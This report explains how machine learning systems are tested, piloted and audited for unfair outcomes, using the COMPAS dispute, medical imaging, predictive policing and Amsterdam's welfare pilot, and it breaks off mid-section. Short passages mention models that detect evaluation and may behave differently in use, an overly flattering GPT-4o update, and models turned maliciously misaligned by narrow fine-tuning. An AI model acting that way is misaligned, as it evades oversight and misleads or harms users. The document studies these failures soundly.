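# Piloting and auditing machine learning systems for unfair and unexpected outcomes

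## What do formal tests, pilots and audits measure?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. Developers give an algorithm many past cases, and it finds patterns that connect the facts of each case with its outcome, so developers don't have to write the decision rules themselves. Public bodies and companies use these systems to decide which welfare claims or tax returns to investigate, which job applicants to interview, which patients need extra care and who sees which advertisement. Chatbots, which produce text rather than decisions, are also built with machine learning.

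A machine learning system can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes about one group of people than about another. It can also behave in ways its developers did not foresee. Organisations look for both problems by testing a system before use, piloting it on a small scale, and auditing or monitoring it afterwards. Their findings depend on when they look and which measure of fairness they calculate.

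### From past cases to a decision

Suppose a city office pays housing benefit, in an invented example loosely similar to a system that Amsterdam piloted on welfare applications. Some applications contain errors that would lead to an overpayment, but the office has too few caseworkers to investigate every application. It has records of several thousand past investigations. Each record contains facts about the application, such as income and household size, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that a machine learning system should learn to predict. Here the label is whether the caseworker found an error.

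During training, the algorithm gives each fact a weight, computes a score for every past application, compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch, repeating these steps many times. The result is a formula that gives a new application a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that it more closely resembles past applications with errors. Someone at the office then picks a threshold, say 0.6, above which the system flags an application for investigation. A lower threshold catches more errors but also leads to investigations of more people who filled in their forms correctly. How to balance these effects is a policy decision, even if a technician sets the threshold.

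### What each stage can show

In formal testing, developers evaluate the system on prepared data against criteria they set in advance, before the office uses it on anyone. Usually they hold back some of the past records during training, let the system score those, and compare the scores with the labels. This gives an estimate of how often the system errs, overall and by group, on applications like the old ones. The test costs little, and it covers missed errors as well as wrong flags because every record already has its label. But the estimate is less reliable when new applicants differ from those in the old records, and it doesn't show what caseworkers will do with a flag. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, make the general point that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled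 settings, which leave out the dynamics of real use. Chatbots are harder to test because their output can vary even when the input stays the same.

The office could next run a silent trial, also called shadow mode. The system scores live applications, and the office records the scores but keeps them from the caseworkers, who carry on as before. The office learns whether the data arrive complete, how today's applicants differ from those in the records, and what share of each group the system would flag. Because caseworkers never see the scores, a wrong flag hurts nobody, but the office also learns nothing about how caseworkers or applicants react to flags. It can find out whether a flag was right only if a caseworker happens to investigate that application anyway.

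In a pilot, the office uses the system's flags on live cases, with real consequences, for a few months or in a few districts before it decides on full use. Caseworkers may trust a high score too readily, or ignore it. Investigations may take a long time for families with complicated papers, and some applicants may withdraw. A pilot is the first stage at which any of these problems can appear in the data, but it subjects real people to investigations because of a system that the office has not yet decided to adopt. It may also include too few cases to reveal rare failures.

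Once the system is in full use, the office can monitor it by continuing to measure it, either repeatedly or continuously. Alternatively, the office or someone else can conduct an audit, a structured examination against stated criteria. Monitoring is better suited to catching changes, such as a gradual rise in one district's flag rate. An audit can also examine the reasons for earlier decisions, such as the choice of a label or threshold. The boundaries are partly conventional. Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", so by their definition the measurements in a pilot are already monitoring. They also include more than fairness and accuracy, dividing monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

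How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access to the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access that different groups typically have. An organisation's own staff can examine the model and its training data. Independent auditors under contract usually get documents and controlled access, while outside researchers and users can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Staff can therefore examine the system in the most technical detail, but outsiders often find behaviour that controlled testing never produced.

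### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

If the benefit formula adds points for a foreign birthplace, the office treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of a protected trait, a characteristic such as race, sex or national origin that discrimination law covers. US lawyers call this disparate treatment. If the formula ignores birthplace but adds points for each change of address in the past year, and recent immigrants move more often, the rule is the same for everybody but still disadvantages one group more. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

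Deleting the protected trait from the data prevents only the most direct unequal treatment, because other features can stand in for it. Equal selection rates don't prove equal treatment either. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two effects cancel. The model selects the same share of each group but still applies different decision logic to individuals depending on their group, which an auditor who only counts outcomes would miss.

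US employment law nevertheless starts with counting outcomes. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces disparate impact to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces the law on job discrimination, later adopted guidelines with a rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact. An auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of the group that the employer selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

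Under the guidelines, a difference in selection rates too small to violate the four-fifths rule may still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger difference may not if it is based on very few people. Even when there is adverse impact, an employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it is valid for the job. The rule therefore shows when to investigate further but does not define fairness.

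Its official standing in the United States is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them, and it included the 1978 guidelines among those interpretations. The opinion does not amend the statute, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes, and it leaves private and state-law claims in place. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The ratio can still be calculated whatever happens to the guidelines, and some laws that require employers to audit hiring software also use it.

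### One table, several answers

In a hypothetical version of the benefit office example, the office knows the truth about every application, whether or not it was flagged. Groups A and B each submit 1,000 applications. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Error in application, system flags it (right) | 280 | 140 |
| Error in application, system misses it (wrong) | 120 | 60 |
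| Sound application, system flags it (wrong) | 120 | 140 |
| Sound application, system leaves it alone (right) | 480 | 660 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A group's base rate is the share of its cases in which the predicted outcome is actually true. In group A, 400 of 1,000 applications contain an error, so the base rate is 40%; in group B it is 20%. The system catches 280 of the 400 errors in group A and 140 of the 200 in group B, so its true positive rate, the share of real errors it catches, is 70% in both groups. The other measures are calculated from the same counts.

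| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Selection rate | all flags ÷ all members | 40% | 28% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ sound applications | 20% | 17.5% |
| False positive share | wrong flags ÷ all members | 12% | 14% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags ÷ all flags | 30% | 50% |

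Which group the system treats worse depends on the measure. Group A has the higher selection rate and the higher false positive rate, so a member of A with a sound application is more likely to be investigated needlessly. But a larger share of group B as a whole is investigated needlessly, because a larger share of B's applications are sound. Flags are also less accurate for B, where only half are correct, compared with seven in ten for A. These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The false positive rate measures the risk to a person who has done nothing wrong, while the false discovery rate is closer to what a caseworker wants to know about a flagged application. The false positive share measures the burden on the whole group.

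Even the impact ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The EEOC wrote its four-fifths rule for jobs, where selection is a benefit. In the example selection is a burden, so the low ratio of 0.70, which fails the rule, belongs to the group that fares better. If the auditor instead counts the applications that the system leaves alone, 60% in group A and 72% in group B, the ratio is 0.83 and the same decisions pass.

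The measures also differ in what an auditor must know to calculate them, so which ones the office can use depends on the stage of testing. Selection rates need no labels, so the office can compute them in a silent trial. For the false discovery rate and the false positive share, the office only needs to know which flagged applications were sound, and it can learn this in a pilot if caseworkers investigate every flag. The false positive rate also requires the number of unflagged applications that were sound. The office has that information for old cases in formal testing, but in a pilot it must investigate some unflagged applications to get it.

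### The base-rate identity

These measures cannot move independently of one another. Write p for a group's base rate, and FPR, FDR and TPR for its false positive rate, false discovery rate and true positive rate. In a group of n people, pn are true cases, and the system catches pn × TPR of them. Those are its right flags. Among all flags, wrong ones stand to right ones as FDR stands to 1 − FDR, so the number of wrong flags is

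pn × TPR × FDR/(1 − FDR).

The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)n people who are not true cases. The n cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

This gives 0.4/0.6 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7 = 0.20 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175 for group B, as in the table. Chouldechova (2017) published an equivalent form of the identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using the share of flags that are right and the share of true cases that the system misses.

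Suppose the office now requires a flag to be equally likely to be correct in both groups. It lowers group B's false discovery rate to 30%, the same as group A's, and the system still catches 70% of the errors in each group. Only p/(1 − p) now differs between the groups, at 0.67 for A and 0.25 for B, so group B's false positive rate has to be 7.5%, against 20% in group A. No change to the software could have avoided this gap while the false discovery rate and the share of errors caught stayed equal across the groups.

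When two groups have different base rates, they cannot have the same false positive rate, false discovery rate and true positive rate, except in two special cases. One is a system that never flags anyone wrongly, such as a perfect predictor. The other is a useless system that catches no true cases. If selection rates must also be equal, the only possible system is one that flags nobody. This is arithmetic about decisions, so it applies to decisions made by caseworkers as much as to those made by software.

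A related theorem covers the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) consider three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, which means, for example, that about 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group should be true cases. The second is that true cases should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not true cases should too. They prove that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. Even satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

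Improving a system on one measure does not always make it worse on another. Suppose better income data let the benefit office halve its wrong flags, to 60 in group A and 70 in group B, while it catches the same errors as before. The false positive rates fall to 10% and 8.75%, the false positive shares to 6% and 7%, and the false discovery rates to about 18% and 33%. Both groups are better off on all three measures, and all three gaps have narrowed. Only the impact ratio moves further from parity, from 0.70 to 0.62, because the remaining flags follow the unequal base rates more closely. Full equality is impossible under the identity, but large improvements are still possible, so an operator who cites the identity to excuse a poor system is misusing it.

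Equalizing two groups' false positive rates can also create a legal problem. An office can often do it by setting a separate threshold for each group, but then two applicants with the same score may get different decisions because of their group, which is unequal treatment in the ordinary sense.

### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this theory grew out of an argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts for predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrest records. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, from which anyone can work out each measure:

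| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (medium or high score) | 59% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False positive share | 22% | 14% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica stressed the false positive rates: Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe answered that the score was equally predictive for both races. That is a claim about the false discovery rate, and the counts roughly support it. In its reply to the company, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. ProPublica had done the calculation itself, but in the same reply it confused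 the two measures. It described 45%, the false positive rate for Black defendants, as the share of higher-risk Black defendants whom the score had misclassified. That share, the false discovery rate, is 37%.

Chouldechova showed that with base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, equal predictive value made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable. But the difference in base rates explains only part of the gap. When ProPublica's counts are put into the identity behind this result, that difference multiplies the Black false positive rate by 1.63 relative to the white rate. The higher true positive rate among Black defendants multiplies it by a further 1.38, and their slightly lower false discovery rate multiplies it by 0.85, which gives the observed ratio of 1.91. With equal true positive and false discovery rates, the ratio would still have been 1.63.

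ProPublica's counts contained an error that no one pointed out for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 reoffenders whom it had followed for less than two years, while dropping the non-reoffenders from the same period. Removing those reoffenders lowers the base rates to 43% and 30% and raises the false discovery rates to 45% and 51%. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding stands. Corrections like this cannot fix the label, because every figure in the dispute treats a new arrest as a new crime. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, none of these measures will reveal it.

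## Why can a system that passed its tests become unfair or surprising in use?

ProPublica's figures describe one set of defendants, scored by one version of COMPAS, with one cut-off between low and higher risk. Every test result is tied to its circumstances in this way. It can go out of date because different people come before the system, because true cases become rarer or more common, or because the system's own decisions change the records. Developers may update the model, and staff may act on the same output differently for different people. (A badly chosen label also causes unfairness, but it does so from the first day.)

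### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it handles in use. For example, most applicants in the benefit office's old records might have had a single employer, while many of today's applicants do irregular work for several. The income features would then mean something slightly different, and the extra mistakes would fall mainly on people with irregular work. Distribution shift easily becomes a fairness problem because the new kind of case is rarely spread evenly across groups.

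*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's system recommended further examination for a larger share of women in a London trial than in tests on old mammograms. The system scores a mammogram and recommends recalling the woman if the score passes a threshold. On 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services, most of them from 2015 and 2016, it recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first human reader. A silent trial followed in the winter of 2023–24 at 12 sites belonging to two services. In the first weeks the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

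The system could still tell true cases from others. The usual measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old data and the silent trial, so the problem was where the scores fell relative to the threshold. The old data already contained a sign of this, since women imaged on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine had a recall rate of 10.9%, against 6.3% on the older model. But only 4,692 of the mammograms came from the newer machine, too few to move the average much.

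After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They suspected that changes in the mix of patients and in the human readers' habits had also contributed, but nobody can say how much each cause mattered. If the newer machines had been mainly in poorer districts, the same fault would have caused an inequality between districts. The trial could not have settled whether such an inequality existed, because two months of screening found only 73 cancers.

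Moving a model to a new population can also open gaps between groups. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025) applied a model developed on Stanford patients, which predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery, to 397,150 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. The rate of prolonged opioid use was 14.7% at Stanford and 34.3% among the veterans, and the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. They had found no differences between groups at Stanford. Among the veterans, the AUC was 0.68 for Hispanic patients and 0.70 for non-Hispanic patients, and 0.63 for patients with earlier opioid prescriptions and 0.68 for those without. Retraining on the veterans' data raised the overall AUC to 0.82, but the gap between patients with and without earlier prescriptions remained.

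A test can be too small to detect a difference between groups, which may explain some of this contrast. The Stanford test set had about 8,300 patients, and a difference of 0.02 in a small group would have been hard to detect.

### When the base rate changes

The simplest shift leaves every type of case looking as it did and changes only how common the true cases are. Take a system that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, and let it score 1,000 people:

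| Base rate | True cases flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 4% |

The base-rate identity also applies to one system at different times or places. The ratio of right to wrong flags is the base rate expressed as odds, multiplied by 0.8/0.2, or 4. At a base rate of 10%, the odds are 1 to 9, so there are four right flags for every nine wrong ones.

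Developers often create this problem themselves. Because true cases are rare, they build a training set with equal numbers of true and other cases and use it to choose a threshold. The scores then reflect the artificial base rate. A score of 0.6 from a well-calibrated model at a 50% base rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. If the real base rate is 10%, those odds fall by a factor of nine, and the same score means a probability of about 14%. An office that set its threshold at 0.6 to investigate only probable errors would mostly investigate sound applications. Even a threshold chosen on real past records may not suit live ones, as Amsterdam found in its welfare pilot.

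*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 11 teams built systems to spot early cancer in images of the oesophagus. To reflect a realistic base rate, the organisers scored the systems with 100 normal images for every image of a tumour. They measured what share of flags would be right with the threshold low enough to catch 90% of tumours. The share was low for most systems, although several were good at ranking tumour images above normal ones. For even half the flags to be right under these conditions, a system can wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of normal images.

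When tumours are rare, a system can have high accuracy even though most of the images it flags have no tumour. One team reported 97% accuracy on images it had held back from training, but only about 5% of the contest's training images showed tumours, so a system that never flagged anything would have scored about 95%. When the team's system was set to catch 90% of tumours, 9% of its flags were right. Another team had an average AUC of 0.95 on the training images and 0.77 on the organisers' separate development set, where about 1% of its flags were right, hardly better than picking images at random. AUC does not depend on how common tumours are, so the second team's failure also involved a change in the images themselves.

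If only the base rate has changed, the system is fairly easy to correct. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks for 30 medical image tasks and varied the ratio between common and rare classes in the deployment data from 1:1 to 10:1. Thresholds tuned on balanced data no longer worked well when the ratio changed. They then estimated the new base rate, adjusted the scores to it and derived the decision rule from the adjusted scores, which reduced the penalty for wrong decisions by 25% on average. Their method needs no new labels, but it assumes that a diseased organ looks the same in the new setting, which may not be true if the scanner is different. Few developers seem to attempt this correction. Of 53 earlier publications that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that explicitly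 mentioned recalibration.

### When decisions shape the data

A system can change the data its operator later uses to judge it. If caseworkers investigate only flagged applications, the next training set will contain labels only for the kind of applicant the current model flags. Similarly, an employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model such a loop with a police force that has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn of red and black balls represents the force's crime records. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back. A red ball sends the officer to A and a black ball to B. If the officer finds a crime, a ball of that colour is added to the urn, which makes another visit to the same area more likely. If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles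 at a random level that depends on the balls the urn started with, so the force never discovers that the crime rates are equal.

The result is worse when the rates are unequal. Suppose an officer's visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. When the urn is evenly split, A supplies 10/21 of the new balls, or 47.6%, which is also its fair share of patrols. But if B gets ahead and holds 60% of the balls, A supplies only (0.4 × 10) / (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 11) of the new ones, or 37.7%. That is less than the 40% it holds, so its share falls further. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets every patrol, even though its crime rate is only one percentage point higher.

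They also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using police records to set the urn model's starting balls and estimates of drug use for the true crime rates. The model assigned 100% of patrols to the first area, when a fair division would have been 56.7%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. They propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to the attention an area gets. If officers go to an area 90% of the time, the force drops 90% of the crimes they discover there before updating the model. With this rule, the simulated urns approached the true rates.

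Ensign and colleagues used mathematics and simulation, so their work doesn't show that any particular police force behaved this way. They assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere, which is generous to the police. They acknowledge that the correction may fail if this assumption is wrong.

In the urn model, the record of crime changes but crime itself does not. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study predictions that also alter the outcome. Their example is a bank that charges borrowers it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data the predictor later receives.

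Their small model, adapted here to lending with invented numbers, shows the effect of retraining. If the bank treated everyone alike, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would default. Suppose the interest rates it sets from its forecasts push each group's default rate further from 50% than this baseline, by one percentage point for every four between the forecast and 50%. The bank forecasts 70% and 30%, sets its rates, and observes defaults of 75% and 25%. After it retrains on those results, defaults move to 76.25% and 23.75%. With repeated retraining, they settle at 76.7% and 23.3%.

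At that point the forecasts match the outcomes in both groups, so the model passes a calibration test. Yet the bank's decisions have widened the gap between the groups from 40 points to 53. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Other forecasts can still have a smaller error. In this example, squared error is lowest if the bank forecasts default rates of 90% and 10%. Those forecasts drive the actual rates to 80% and 20%, and defaults are easier to predict when their rates are closer to 0% or 100%. A bank that allowed for its own influence and cared only about accuracy would therefore widen the gap further, to 60 points.

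Repeatedly retraining a model does not always make its predictions settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they do settle if the data respond only weakly to changes in the model and the way the model measures error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, retraining can fail to settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the result to cases where the data respond strongly. In the simplest case, the average outcome is a stable signal, which the model cannot affect, plus β times the model's own prediction. Each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the resting point by β, so predictions move further and further from that point when β is greater than 1. If the developers add a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, the multiplier becomes β/(1 + δ), and a large enough penalty makes the predictions settle on a multiple of the stable signal.

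That result is encouraging about stability, but stable predictions can still be unfair. Hardt also lets β differ from case to case. Without the penalty, the resting prediction is the signal divided by 1 − β. If two groups had the same underlying signal but β values of 0.2 and 0.5, their predictions would end up at 1.25 and 2 times that signal. The predictions would be most exaggerated for the people whose lives they influence most. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, lists a variant of retraining that adds protection for under-represented groups, so some researchers in the field treat stability and fairness as separate aims.

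### When the model ages or changes

Even without feedback, hospitals, patients and record systems change over time, sometimes suddenly. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, one sepsis-warning model produced 43% more alerts, and its operators temporarily switched it off (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*). A gradual decline in a model's performance is harder to notice, especially if it affects one group more than another. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance drift that differs across subpopulations.

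Davis and colleagues tracked the fairness of surgical risk models over time, using 1,739,666 operations at Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Every quarter from 2014 on, they compared the models' errors between Black and white patients and between women and men. They left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever its predicted probabilities drifted away from actual outcomes for patients as a whole. This happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission. The updates adjusted the scores without rebuilding the models.

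The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but the decline was larger for Black patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models that were not updated. Updates returned this gap to about its original size for readmission, partly limited the widening for death and made no difference for pneumonia. Other gaps, such as the racial gap in calibration, were mostly stable throughout the decade.

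A gap between groups can shrink because predictions get worse for one of them. The unaltered pneumonia model's probabilities became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, so the two sexes became more equal. Updating the model improved predictions for men more than for women, which left a wider gap than in the unaltered model. An office that monitored only the gap would have preferred the unaltered model, even though no patient benefits when equality comes from worse predictions for men.

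Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They ran many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, women made up only 9% of the cases, and the models were reconstructions that no surgeon was using. The study therefore provides good evidence that gaps between groups can widen or narrow over ten years and that model updates can also change them, but little evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

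Chatbot developers update their models more often and more extensively, and a change that improves average ratings can introduce a new fault. For example, OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model too flattering.

### When staff treat the same output differently

In the benefit office's table, the system wrongly flags 20% of group A's sound applications and 17.5% of group B's. If caseworkers make a quick check before opening an investigation, they might dismiss half of the wrong flags in group A but only a fifth in group B, perhaps because they find A's explanations easier to follow. They would then investigate 60 of A's 600 sound applications, or 10%, and 112 of B's 800, or 14%. Group B would now fare worse than group A, although it fared better in the software test, and measuring the software alone would not reveal this change.

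A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, and made release without a money bond the recommended default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The judges may have seen something relevant that the court records omit.

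An experiment can avoid that objection, though it is less realistic. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online volunteers to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be rearrested before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's score. Seeing the score led participants to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white ones. Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but its size in a courtroom could be quite different, because these participants were not judges and no one's liberty was at stake.

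### More users

A chatbot can surprise its developers after release, even if the model hasn't changed, because heavy use can bring out behaviour that testers never saw. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 100,000 replies. The chance that 10,000 test replies contain no instance of it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. After release, 100 million replies will contain about 1,000 instances.

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how much a clean test proves. If n independent trials produce no faults, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no faults when the true rate is p, equal to 5% and solving for p. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained it to doctors. A clean run of 10,000 replies therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 10,000.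 A rate just under that bound would still mean almost 30,000 faults in 100 million replies. Testers would need about 300,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 fault even once.

The bound is looser for small groups. If 200 of the 10,000 test prompts are in Somali and none produces a failure, the bound for Somali speakers is 1.5%, fifty times the overall bound.

The rule also depends on test prompts resembling those of real users, and often they don't. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently in use.

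Developers can learn more from testing by estimating the probability that each prompt produces an undesirable reply, even when that probability is too small for one to show up in a handful of tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes how to make these estimates and use them to forecast behavior after release. The method measures how the highest probabilities in the sample grow as prompts are added, then extends that trend to the number of prompts expected after release. The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on users' prompts resembling the sample, so the paper suggests drawing test prompts from past usage or small beta tests.

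### Larger models

Scale can also refer to the model itself. A larger model, or one trained further, may do things its predecessor could not do at all, so tests of the predecessor are a poor guide to the new model's behavior. Researchers have disagreed for several years about how abruptly such abilities appear.

Wei, Tay and colleagues started the argument over emergent abilities with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They used "emergent" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On simple arithmetic, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and performance jumped at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Nobody could have predicted the jump by extending the curve from the smaller models.

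Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported in larger models came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each symbol right 50% of the time scores about 0.1%. At 80% per symbol it scores about 11%, and at 95% about 60%, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. When they gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

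Their reply matters for forecasting, since a finer measure may help people see changes coming. It is less comforting to people affected by a system, because a working computer attack, like a correct sum, usually needs every step to be right. Gradual improvement at each step can therefore still bring a sudden change in what the model can do.

Later experiments suggest that a model's abilities depend on more than its size. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models of the same size several times from different random starting points. On some tasks, the runs split into successes and failures. The proportion of successes rose gradually with size, but a developer who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump in performance.

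Further training can also change a model abruptly without any increase in its size. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained chatbots to write insecure computer code and found that some then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, in up to half of the replies to certain test questions. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had reproduced the effect with other narrow training data in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in models as small as half a billion parameters, and observed a rapid transition during training. Both teams chose harmful training data on purpose, so their rates don't estimate how often ordinary updates cause such changes. But a developer who checked only the code-writing task would have missed the malicious advice on other subjects.

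## What did Amsterdam's welfare pilot find that earlier tests had not?

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine learning system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city tested it for unfairness before it affected anyone's application, found that it wrongly flagged too many foreign nationals, and corrected the problem. In the live pilot that followed, the system wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, and women more often than men.

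Much of the public evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and had the city run tests on its data. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the newsroom's method and results.

### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass doubtful ones to an enforcement department. Its investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted Smart Check to do the first screening instead of caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it did investigate,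 and show less bias than its caseworkers. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and it avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnic background. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether a flagged application needs investigating, another investigates it, and a third makes the decision.

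The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the results. For example, one curve might turn an applicant's number of registered addresses into points, so staff can see how much the addresses contributed to the score. This helps when an applicant disputes a decision, but it cannot show whether the model wrongly flags one group more often than another. The same curve applies to everyone, but it adds more points for a group whose members move house more often.

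The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether a case had been "investigation-worthy", a broader category than fraud, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This was largely because the records covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. The model learned to separate useful investigations from needless ones within that group, but it was used to assess everyone who applied.

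Smart Check flagged any application with a score above 0.56. That threshold could be too low for ordinary applications, because the model was trained on old investigations, where a high share of cases were worth investigating. If that share was half in the training cases but only 7% in live applications, a score of 0.56 that was well calibrated on the training cases would mean about a 9% chance that a live application was worth investigating. The real figure could differ, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and nobody knows how many cases they missed.

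### The pre-pilot and the city's measure of fairness

The city then ran the model on applications submitted between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. City investigators re-examined the flagged applications and recorded whether each flag was justified. Like a silent trial, this "pre-pilot" had no consequences for applicants, but it also provided a label for every flag.

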